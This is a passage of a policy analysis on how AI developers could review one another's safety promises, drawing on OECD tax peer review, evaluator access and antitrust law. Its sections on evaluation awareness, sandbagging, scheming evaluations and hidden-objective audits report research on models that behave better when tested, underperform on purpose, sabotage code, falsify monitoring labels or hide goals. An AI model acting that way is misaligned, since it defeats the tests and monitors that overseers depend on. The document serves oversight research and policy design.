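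The table gives the maximum penalties, and what they would mean for Larkfield if it had annual revenue of 10 billion dollars.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Share of Larkfield's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | 1 million dollars per violation | 0.01% |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | 1 million dollars for a first violation, 3 million for later ones | 0.01%, then 0.03% |
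| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | 3% |

A single Californian fine would barely affect Larkfield, which could easily lose more by delaying an important model for a week. The maximum European fine would be 300 million dollars. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which might hurt more than the fine. But four months is a short time to investigate a developer and complete a case, and there is no record yet of how strictly the Commission will use these powers.

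SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they implement or comply with their frameworks, which would be especially useful to a peer review. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It isn't expressly limited to public statements, so it could arguably cover answers to a reviewer's questionnaire. If Larkfield told the secretariat that it had finished its biology test before release, and an employee had emails showing otherwise, the attorney general might have a case about the false answer without proving that the model was dangerous. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations.

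The duty to comply also gives developers a legal reason to promise less, which strengthens the case for a common minimum.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A peer review finding also has no automatic legal effect under any of the three laws, so an attorney general or the Commission would have to investigate and prove the breach independently.

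### Contracts, insurance and customers

Governments could apply a sanction sooner by refusing to buy from a developer with a bad review. The US Defense Department's record gives little reason to expect this. In July 2025, days after xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the department awarded it a contract worth up to 200 million dollars. In February 2026 the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company had refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. Losing government business is evidently a serious threat, but in that case the government used it against a developer that was keeping a restriction. A procurement rule would be more reliable if it tied eligibility to a published review and left officials little discretion.

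Insurers have a more direct interest in safety because they pay for accidents. They could charge Larkfield more after a bad review, or refuse to cover it. In late 2025, however, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An insurer that doesn't cover the risk has no reason to read the review. Ordinary insurance also has limits far below the cost of a catastrophe, so the premium would reflect only part of the risk.

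Customers can respond quickly to a public dispute. After the administration's break with Anthropic, the company's Claude app rose to first place in Apple's US store. But that dispute was front-page news, and a finding that a developer had completed a test two weeks late would attract far less attention. Large business customers are more likely to act on such a finding. A bank that buys access to Larkfield's model could require a current review in its contract, as companies already require security certificates from suppliers.

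Such a contract could also work like the minimum tax. Suppose Larkfield would save three weeks and 2 million dollars by skipping its biology test. If its main customers refused to use the model until an outside laboratory had run an equivalent test at Larkfield's expense, Larkfield would lose both savings and have little reason to skip the test. The customers wouldn't have to agree on a punishment. But the laboratory would need enough access to the model to run the test properly.

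## What a reviewer of an AI developer would need to see

The access a reviewer needs depends on what they are trying to find out. Tax reviewers start with a great deal of information, because tax law is public and members deal with one another. Larkfield, by contrast, keeps its test records and security measures private, and may use models internally for months before announcing them.

### Five levels of access

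Reviewers could work from public documents, queries to the released model, queries with the safeguards removed, internal records and interviews, or model internals. A reviewer doesn't have to use these in order, and might read every record without querying the model.

Larkfield's public documents, including its safety framework and model cards, show what it promised, when it changed the wording, and whether it published what it said it would. Outsiders noticed without any private access that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card. But when a model card describes a test, readers have only Larkfield's word that the test took place. The wording is also often vague, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks work better for a company's own risk management than for outside accountability. Publishing these documents carries little risk if Larkfield leaves out the test questions,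 which could help attackers and might end up in the training data of its next model.

Anyone with an account can query the released model, which is enough to check whether safeguards exist and how much effort it takes to get round them. Extracting dangerous instructions proves that the safeguards can fail, but failing to extract them is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work. If a certain kind of question gets a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a reviewer who makes 300 attempts has only a 26 per cent chance of seeing one, and would need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Limits on the number of queries can therefore leave evaluators without statistically significant results, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out. Reviewers also can't learn from queries what Larkfield tested before release. Giving them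 this access adds little risk, because customers already have it.

A model usually has two layers of safeguards. Filters outside the model block dangerous questions and answers, and the developer also trains the model itself to refuse. Larkfield can switch off the filters, but to remove the refusals it needs a separate version of the model, either one saved before the safety training or one retrained to answer everything. Biologists can use that version to measure how much help the model could give. They still can't prove that it lacks an ability, because nobody can try every possible prompt and the result depends on the testers' skill. Testing this version is also riskier, because a thief with a reviewer's password would have access to an unprotected model, and the transcript of a successful biology test may itself be dangerous.

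Internal records include test logs, minutes of release decisions, incident reports and emails. A reviewer can use them, together with staff interviews, to establish whether Larkfield took the steps it promised. An interview may reveal something missing from the files, such as a manager's instruction to end a test early. Reviewers can learn little from records about whether a test was any good, and a dishonest company can withhold or alter them. The main risk of disclosing the records is commercial, since they may reveal training methods and release plans, but an intruder could also use a detailed description of Larkfield's security.

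Model internals are the weights, the activations (the numbers inside the model while it works on an answer), the training data and the training records. Reviewers can use them to look for things that a model's answers don't reveal. In a March 2025 experiment listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. Four teams who hadn't been told the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the one that could only query the model did not. Four teams are a small sample, and an objective that a model acquired by accident might be harder to find. No current method can use the weights to guarantee that a model is safe.

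Weights also carry the most serious security risk, because a thief who copies them can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. Reviewers can run experiments on weights that stay on Larkfield's servers, so they don't need their own copy.

Researchers often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they don't agree on what "grey-box" means. *Expanding External Access* uses it for a limited view inside the model, such as access to some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses it for logs, prompts and traces of what an AI agent did, without any view inside the model. Larkfield could promise "grey-box access" and deliver either one, so terms of reference should list the files and tools instead.

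### Which level settles each part of a promise

Larkfield promised that before releasing each new model, it would test whether the model could help with biological weapons, and would add safeguards if the result was above its threshold. A reviewer would need different kinds of access to check the six elements of that promise.

| Element | Access that would settle it | What would remain uncertain |
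|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage: it tested every new model | Internal records: a list of all models, including unreleased ones, to compare with the list of tests | Whether the list of models is complete |
| 2. Timing: it finished before release | Internal records: the dated test log | Whether someone changed the dates |
| 3. Quality: the test would have revealed the ability | Queries with safeguards removed, and the records of the original test; model internals if the model might hide what it can do | Whether a better test would find more |
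| 4. Threshold: it was fixed before the result | Public documents if the framework contains a number; otherwise internal records | Whether the threshold was sensible |
| 5. Decision: a named person compared the two | Internal records and interviews | Whether that person was free to decide otherwise |
| 6. Safeguards: they exist and work | Queries to the released model | Whether attackers know a method the reviewers didn't try |

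Reviewers could check coverage, timing, threshold and decision without access to the model. A review of procedure therefore depends mostly on records and interviews, and Larkfield can't refuse one just because sharing its weights would be dangerous.

A reviewer with access to the records can also check them against each other. If Larkfield claims that 40 volunteers took part in a two-week test in March, it should have recruitment emails, records of payments to the volunteers and a log of the computing time they used. Forging all of these consistently would be hard without involving several employees, any of whom might disclose the forgery.

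The claim that a model is safe is a different matter. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Apollo Research, which tests models for this behaviour, proposes that developers should be able to make four claims before they continue:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developer;
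- strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so;
- it never attempted to do so while the company was using it internally;
- someone would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Reviewers would need the training records to check the claim about training. They would want to query several versions of the model to check the tests, and they would need logs of everything it did inside the company to check internal use. To find out whether anyone would detect subversive reasoning, they would have to read the model's raw reasoning (the working notes it writes before it answers) and try to get bad behaviour past the company's monitors. Even then, nobody could read millions of logs closely enough to be sure the model had never tried to misbehave.

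Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught recent incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound because a model can do damage inside a company before there is a final version to test.

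In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, used deep access to find gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. OpenAI then acted to close gaps.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The closest thing to peer review between developers took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. They published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models.

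OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other little more access than a customer has. According to OpenAI (2025), all the models under test were already public, and OpenAI ran its tests through Anthropic's public API. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, but the refusals trained into the models stayed in place. Neither company received the other's weights or test records.

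| What OpenAI tested | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Following the operator's rules when a user tries to override them | Best of the models tested | o3 slightly behind, the others further behind |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | Weaker than o3 and o4-mini | o3 and o4-mini did better |
| Answering hard factual questions without browsing | Refused up to 70 per cent of the time | o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more answers |
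| Scheming | Sonnet 4 among the best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on | o3 among the best; o4-mini weak |

Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models found o3 to be the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped more readily with misuse, including requests about drug synthesis and biological weapons, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Neither company's tests found signs of serious misalignment in any model.

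Each company learned something from the other's methods. OpenAI said that Anthropic had tested some unusual areas, such as whistleblowing, and that the results largely supported OpenAI's existing research priorities. It also found the tests fairly easy to run, though it thought shared tools would make them easier. This is encouraging for peer review because it suggests effort wouldn't be the main obstacle to repeating the exercise.

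The comparisons between models are less reliable, partly because each company knew its own models better. In one of OpenAI's tests, the prompts came from people who had worked out how to break particular models, and OpenAI reused those prompts on the others, which may have had different weaknesses. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models looked worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected for the automated grader's mistakes. A reviewed developer should therefore be able to see the transcripts and challenge the grading before anyone publishes a score.

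A more basic limitation of the exercise as a check on promises is that neither company asked whether the other had followed its safety framework. All the models had already been released, so a bad result couldn't have delayed a release, and OpenAI had replaced some of its models with GPT-5 before the results came out. The exercise produced evidence about how models behaved under difficult conditions, and it would have helped with the sixth element in the Larkfield table and a little with the third.

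Briefly reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. iAfrica reported that researchers at both companies still planned to extend the tests to more topics and hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would take up the idea. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* later reported that the two companies had come close to a new agreement, but no results of a second exchange appear to be public.

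Developers have continued to test competitors' models without an exchange. In October 2025, Anthropic published a study that put more than 300,000 queries to models from four developers, including itself, to see how the models handled conflicts between values. In July 2026, Anthropic used simulated workplaces to test models from several developers and described cases in which the models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AI systems. Tests like these don't depend on a competitor's goodwill, but they can cover only what the competitor has put on sale.

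### What outside reviewers of risk reports saw

Outside reviewers have seen much more when examining risk reports, in which a developer sets out its evidence that the danger from its models is acceptably low. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, concluding that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and asked METR to review the argument.

METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment, but it was reviewing a case Anthropic had built. This is easier than building one from scratch, and it lets the developer choose which evidence to present first.

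In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted text and other materials. METR said the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

A review two months later was more critical. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research, and found that this section of the risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's evidence included five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The weakness was in the reasoning, so finding it didn't require access to the model's weights. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

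METR also ran an exercise with four developers at once in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it had more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. The exercise shows that several competitors will open their internal systems to the same outsider in the same period, which any shared review would require, but not that they would open them to one another.

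These reviews still depend on someone asking for them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but hadn't done so. Under the tax system, Country B is reviewed every year whether or not anyone requests it.

In September 2026, leading developers committed to giving outside evaluators deeper access, like that of employees, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

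The first results show how little of that evidence may reach the public. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. A second opinion would be especially useful because much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, but the redactions prevent anyone else from giving one.

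METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Negotiations over what evaluators may publish have been difficult. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over publication until at least early October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removed only secret details and that reviewers could disclose any large cuts.

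METR's rule would matter even more in a peer review than in a public report, because the members approving a finding about Larkfield would be its competitors and couldn't see the redacted evidence. They would at least need to know which findings depended on that evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it has reason to believe that someone is testing it, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can mislead even a reviewer who has excellent access and runs every test correctly. A reviewer reading a tax law doesn't have this problem, because the law's content is the same whether or not someone is reviewing it.

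If a model misbehaves in a share *r* of real tasks, recognises a share *a* of tests and always behaves well when it recognises one, reviewers will see it misbehave in only *r* × (1 − *a*) of their tests. A model that misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks and recognises 90 per cent of tests will fail 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, of them. In 1,000 tests, reviewers would see about five failures instead of 50. Running another 10,000 tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

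Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. That September, Anthropic reported that about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a remark by the model that the exchange might be a test. The model may have detected the test in more of them without mentioning it.

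Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this reasoning itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR warned in 2026 that awareness of being tested could also weaken Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

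More realistic tests help to some extent. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made its simulated test environment realistic enough that models could no longer reliably tell it from real use by its surroundings. But when asked directly, models could still use the tasks to reliably distinguish the institute's alignment tests, which look for unwanted goals and behaviour, from ordinary harmless work. This doesn't show whether they recognised the tests without being asked. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure of how easily its automated audits can be told apart from real use, and studied whether giving the auditor real company resources made the audits more convincing.

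Reviewers can also read a model's reasoning for signs of test awareness, but the reasoning is an incomplete record. In an Anthropic study from April 2025, researchers included hints to the answers in their questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Another check is to suppress the activity inside a model that seems to represent awareness of a test and see whether its behavior changes. When Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved worse in some cases. This check is promising, but it requires access to the model's activations.

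Logs of real use may be the best evidence of how a model behaves, because they record it doing actual work. Even a reviewer who mainly cares about the model therefore has reason to examine the developer's internal records. Logs can't answer every question, though. For example, a reviewer shouldn't wait until someone tries to build a weapon to learn how the model would respond.

Larkfield's biology test measures an ability, so it is less exposed to this problem than a test of honesty. A model that recognised the test could distort the result only by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To check for this, the reviewers could retrain a copy of the model to do its best on similar but harmless tasks, then see whether its score on the biology test jumped.

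Evaluation awareness would also make it hard to reuse one set of questions the way the OECD does. A fixed set of tests would become easier for models to recognise with each use and might end up in training data, so reviewers would have to keep writing new tests and keep them secret from the companies under review.

### Secure rooms, supervised tests and cryptographic proof

The simplest way to protect secrets during a review is to keep them on the developer's premises. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the review team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.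 They note that companies already share secrets under controlled conditions with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks.

A reviewer who reads files in a secure room can't take them away but can still remember an idea. Stan reports that developers have discussed having their own staff watch the reviewers and forbidding anyone to review two companies at once. Any such observers should stay out of interviews, because employees will be less frank with a manager's representative in the room. A ban on reviewing two companies at once would be reasonable, and a shared secretariat could comply by giving each developer a separate team. The secretariat would then need someone else to make sure that the teams applied the same standard.

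Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. Larkfield could let a model read 50,000 internal messages and report only those about the biology test. The reviewers would have to choose the model and write its instructions, because a summary by Larkfield's own model would be another form of self-report.

The reviewers could test a model by writing the questions and watching Larkfield run them. Larkfield would keep the weights, and the reviewers would see the answers, or only the scores if the answers were dangerous. But Larkfield would see the questions, which reviewers want to keep secret so they can reuse them with the next developer. The reviewers would also have to trust that the model being tested was the one Larkfield intended to release.

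Cryptography can address the second problem. A program can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the file that contains a model's weights. Changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights. Larkfield could deposit the fingerprint with the secretariat when it ran the test. If the released model had a different fingerprint, the secretariat would know that Larkfield had changed the model after the test. Someone would still have to watch Larkfield compute the fingerprints from the real files, because customers never receive the weights and can't check for themselves.

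A fingerprint would also help show when a review is out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that they lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Since even a small correction changes the fingerprint, the terms would have to define which changes require a new test.

Special hardware could run the test while keeping each side's material secret from the other. Some chips, including Nvidia's recent data-centre processors, can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. Larkfield would load its encrypted model, and the reviewers would load their encrypted questions. The chip would run the test and sign a statement containing the score and the digital fingerprints of the model and the test. But Larkfield owns the machine, and in October 2025 academic researchers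 showed that someone with physical access could extract the secret keys from servers with this kind of protection, using equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. The hardware should therefore be in a place that Larkfield doesn't control alone.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing about the secret inputs, would not depend on trusting the chip. Larkfield could use one to prove, without disclosing any weights, that a model with a given fingerprint had produced particular answers. But these proofs are slow to produce. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo built a system called zkLLM that took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a test with 5,000 prompts would take one machine about 52 days, and the leading models are much larger. Brundage and colleagues think that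 audits at the highest of their four levels of assurance, which could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

Even a perfect proof covers only the run that Larkfield chose to submit. If its model has a 30 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold on each run, Larkfield could run the test five times and have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one good result to prove. The terms would have to require Larkfield to register each test before running it and to report every result. To find out whether Larkfield had run other tests in secret, reviewers would again need to see its computing logs and talk to the people who ran the tests.

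## Why competitors might review one another too gently or too harshly

In a peer review, Larkfield's competitors would read its computing logs and question its staff, and would learn a great deal that a competitor would like to know. Governments that review each other's tax practices also compete, for investment and for profits to tax, though they can look like safer reviewers because they seem to be colleagues in a shared project. This rivalry is one of the reasons they want each other checked.

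### How countries compete over tax

Suppose a small country taxes profits at 25 per cent and its own companies earn 100 million dollars. If it cuts the rate to 5 per cent, it loses 20 million in tax from those companies and needs more than 400 million of foreign profit to raise its total revenue. A large country whose companies earn 10 billion would lose 2 billion and need more than 40 billion from abroad. That is why most tax havens are small. A country can avoid this loss with a special regime that offers the low rate only to foreign groups, while still taxing its own companies at 25 per cent. Reviewers under Action 5 look for such regimes.

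Countries that lose profits this way can cut their own rates in response. The average rate worldwide fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to under 25 per cent by 2020, and competition was probably one of the causes. A government may want every country to stop offering special deals, but be unwilling to withdraw its own until it can see that its neighbours have withdrawn theirs.

AI developers are in a similar position. If Larkfield spends three weeks on its biology test, it loses three weeks to any competitor that skips the test. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a possible race to the bottom in which companies sacrifice safety for the next product. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A government might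 make a similar conditional offer about tax.

A developer has more to lose than a state. If state A loses 20 million dollars of revenue to state B, it can raise another tax, and the loss doesn't threaten its survival. A developer that falls a generation behind may lose its customers and then its investors. The Inclusive Framework also has more than 140 members, so one member's grudge rarely matters, while five or six developers would review one another repeatedly. Because the OECD's permanent staff draft the findings, an official from A never has to write the criticism of B.

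### The reviewer's choice

Suppose Wexcombe, a fictional competitor, reviews Larkfield and discovers that Larkfield skipped its biology test. If Wexcombe reports this, Larkfield will have to run the test on its next model and lose three weeks, and Wexcombe will gain some sales. But Larkfield may retaliate when it reviews Wexcombe.

Let *G* be Wexcombe's gain from reporting, *m* the chance that Larkfield gets to review it, *p* the chance that Larkfield then retaliates, and *L* what the retaliation would cost. If Wexcombe cares only about money, it will keep quiet when

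*G* < *m* × *p* × *L*

Suppose that the three weeks are worth $6 million in sales to Larkfield's competitors, that there is a 50% chance Larkfield will retaliate, and that retaliation would cost Wexcombe $20 million. These amounts are invented to show how different arrangements change the choice. All sums in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Gain from reporting | Expected cost of retaliation | Better for Wexcombe |
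|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers review each other | 6 | 1 × 0.5 × 20 = 10 | Keep quiet |
| Six developers, with one reviewer chosen by lot | 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 | Keep quiet |
| The same, but the reviewer is anonymous and *p* falls to 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.4 | Report |
| Six developers, a named reviewer, and a third party that re-examines one review in ten | 1.2 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.7 | 2 | Report |

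When Larkfield and Wexcombe are the only two developers, each faces the same trade-off in reviewing the other. Each can learn to overlook the other's faults without ever discussing it.

Random assignment helps less than one might expect. In a group of six, Larkfield has only a one in five chance of reviewing Wexcombe next time. But the customers Larkfield loses will also spread over five competitors. If they spread evenly, Wexcombe's gain shrinks as fast as its risk, so the size of the group doesn't change the balance between them. Larkfield can also wait, because with a new draw every year it has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of reviewing Wexcombe at least once in five years.

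Anonymity would work less well in practice than in the table because, with five possible reviewers, Larkfield might recognise Wexcombe from its questions or from how its staff think about testing.

Adding reviewers can even make it more likely that nobody reports a fault. Suppose every reviewer gains 6 million if somebody reports it, and whoever does so expects to lose 2 million to retaliation. A sole reviewer would report. Two reviewers may each hope that the other will do it, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If *k* reviewers all reason alike, each stays silent with the probability *x* that makes reporting and silence equally attractive, so 6 × *x*^(*k*−1) = 2. The chance that nobody reports is then *x*^*k*, or 11 per cent with two reviewers, 19 per cent with three and 25 per cent with five. Reviewers should therefore write down their findings separately and send them to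 the secretariat before they talk to each other, which would at least show who had missed a fault that a colleague found.

In the last row of the table, a reviewer has a reason not to miss a fault. A third party repeats one review in ten, and a reviewer found to have let a fault pass loses 15 million, perhaps because it forfeits its own clean report for a year and some customers leave. With only two developers, the penalty would have to exceed 40 million to have the same effect. The third party would also need as much access as the original reviewer.

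Real reviewers care about more than money. A biologist on Wexcombe's team may refuse to ignore a dangerous test failure, whatever the effect on sales. But her managers decide who joins the team and how much time it gets, so they can produce a lenient review without asking anybody to lie.

### Exaggerating a competitor's faults

Wexcombe could also report a fault that does not exist. If it persuades the other members that Larkfield's test was too weak, Larkfield may have to run a longer one before its next release, and Wexcombe benefits equally from the delay whether or not the complaint is true.

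In the table's anonymous arrangement, a false finding earns 1.2 million and has an expected cost of 0.4 million, so it pays as well as a true one. When two developers review each other, fear of retaliation discourages both true and false findings. Any protection for critics will therefore also protect dishonest ones unless somebody checks the evidence.

A false accusation is easier to check than an omission, because Wexcombe has to say what Larkfield did wrong and the secretariat can look it up. If the secretariat exposed half of all false findings and the penalty were again 15 million, lying would cost Wexcombe 7.5 million on average. The secretariat could check every adverse finding, since there would be fewer of them than clean reports.

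It would have more trouble with a matter of opinion. Wexcombe might honestly call a test inadequate while applying a standard it would never apply to itself. Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for this, which is another reason to ask whether an outside biologist approved the test rather than whether the test was good.

An American company has used a safety body against a competitor in much this way. In 1971, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. One of its executives was vice-chairman of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the relevant safety code. After a smaller company, Hydrolevel, began selling a competing device, he helped draft a question to the committee about a design like Hydrolevel's. The committee's chairman wrote a reply that made the design sound dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller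 used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. The founders of an AI review should expect to be held liable for a reviewer's dishonesty even if they knew nothing about it.

Reviewers are more tempted to exaggerate a finding when its consequences are greater. A tax recommendation has few immediate effects and appears almost two years late, so a government gains little by inventing one. A review that could block a release would be much more useful to a dishonest competitor. If the review takes place after a model's release, the competitor can't use it to delay that model, though a finding might still delay the next one.

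### Faults that nobody wants found

A reviewer may be reluctant to report a fault it shares. Suppose Wexcombe notices that Larkfield's biology test ignores an important way of using the model, and that its own test does the same. If publishing this creates a 20 per cent chance of a new law that would cost each developer 50 million dollars, Wexcombe's expected loss from reporting the fault is 10 million dollars. Choosing reviewers by lot and keeping them anonymous wouldn't reduce that loss, because it comes from publication rather than retaliation by Larkfield.

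Developers also have a financial reason to get the fault fixed. If it has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost each developer a billion dollars in lawsuits and emergency laws, keeping quiet costs each of them 50 million dollars on average. American nuclear operators reached a similar conclusion after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But developers might still prefer to fix the fault without telling anyone, and the public would go on trusting tests that had been inadequate for years.

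No legislature can punish all the members of the Inclusive Framework for a shared failure, but they have a common interest in making their project look successful. A scheme for AI could require the secretariat to tell a public authority about any serious fault it finds at two or more developers. The reviewers would then have no say in whether to disclose it.

### What a competitor could learn

Wexcombe might learn from Larkfield's test records that Larkfield's next model is due in March, that it took twice as much computing power as the last one, and that an expensive training method failed. The failure could be the most valuable of these, because Wexcombe could cancel the same experiment and save months, and Larkfield would never be able to prove why Wexcombe had cancelled it. Even safety results are commercial information, since a model that gives untrained volunteers a lot of help in a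 laboratory will probably also help paying customers there.

If a developer such as Larkfield sent its competitors a dated notice after finishing a safety test, they would learn that a release was near. Larkfield could instead file the notice with the secretariat, which could pass it on once the model was public.

Showing a trade secret to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement does not normally end its legal protection. American and EU law both protect secrets that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep. But Larkfield would have to show that Wexcombe had taken or used the secret, and a court might not decide the case until long after the secret had lost its value.

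It is better to keep the information away from people who could use it. Companies that plan to merge already do this with "clean teams", small groups who may examine the other side's prices and customers but don't help sell against it. Wexcombe could choose reviewers who do not work on its models and forbid them to discuss what they see with colleagues who do. This separation is harder to maintain in AI than in a merger, because the people who best understand safety tests often work closely with those who train the models.

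A cooling-off period would keep the reviewers away from such work for some time afterwards. After twelve months, knowing a competitor's planned release dates would mostly be useless, but knowing a good training method might still be valuable. Talented researchers may also be unwilling to spend a year away from the newest models. And a reviewer could resign from Wexcombe and join another developer the next day, because California, where most leading American developers are based, voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. An agreement between developers not to hire each other's reviewers could itself break competition law.

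Redaction is easier, but whoever redacts a document controls what the reviewer sees. If Larkfield blacks out a page, somebody from the secretariat should read the original and confirm that the hidden text doesn't change the finding.

Besides being inconvenient, these precautions make the reviewers less useful. Competitors are attractive reviewers because they know how to train and test the most capable models. The expertise of Wexcombe's reviewers adds less the further they are from that work and the less they are allowed to read.

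### What competition law forbids

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But courts condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them.

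Felstead thinks a court might treat an agreed pause in AI development as a limit on output. Each company could still pause on its own, because a breach of section 1 requires an agreement. He also considers having each developer sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test the models and tell developers when to pause. This would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. The features that would make a pause work, such as notification and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

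Safety may not excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers, but few company lawyers would want to test this.

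EU law has a similar structure. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and looser coordination. It is especially relevant to AI because it mentions agreements that limit "technical development". If an agreement is anti-competitive by its nature, as when competitors tell each other their future prices, the European Commission does not have to prove that it had any effect. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

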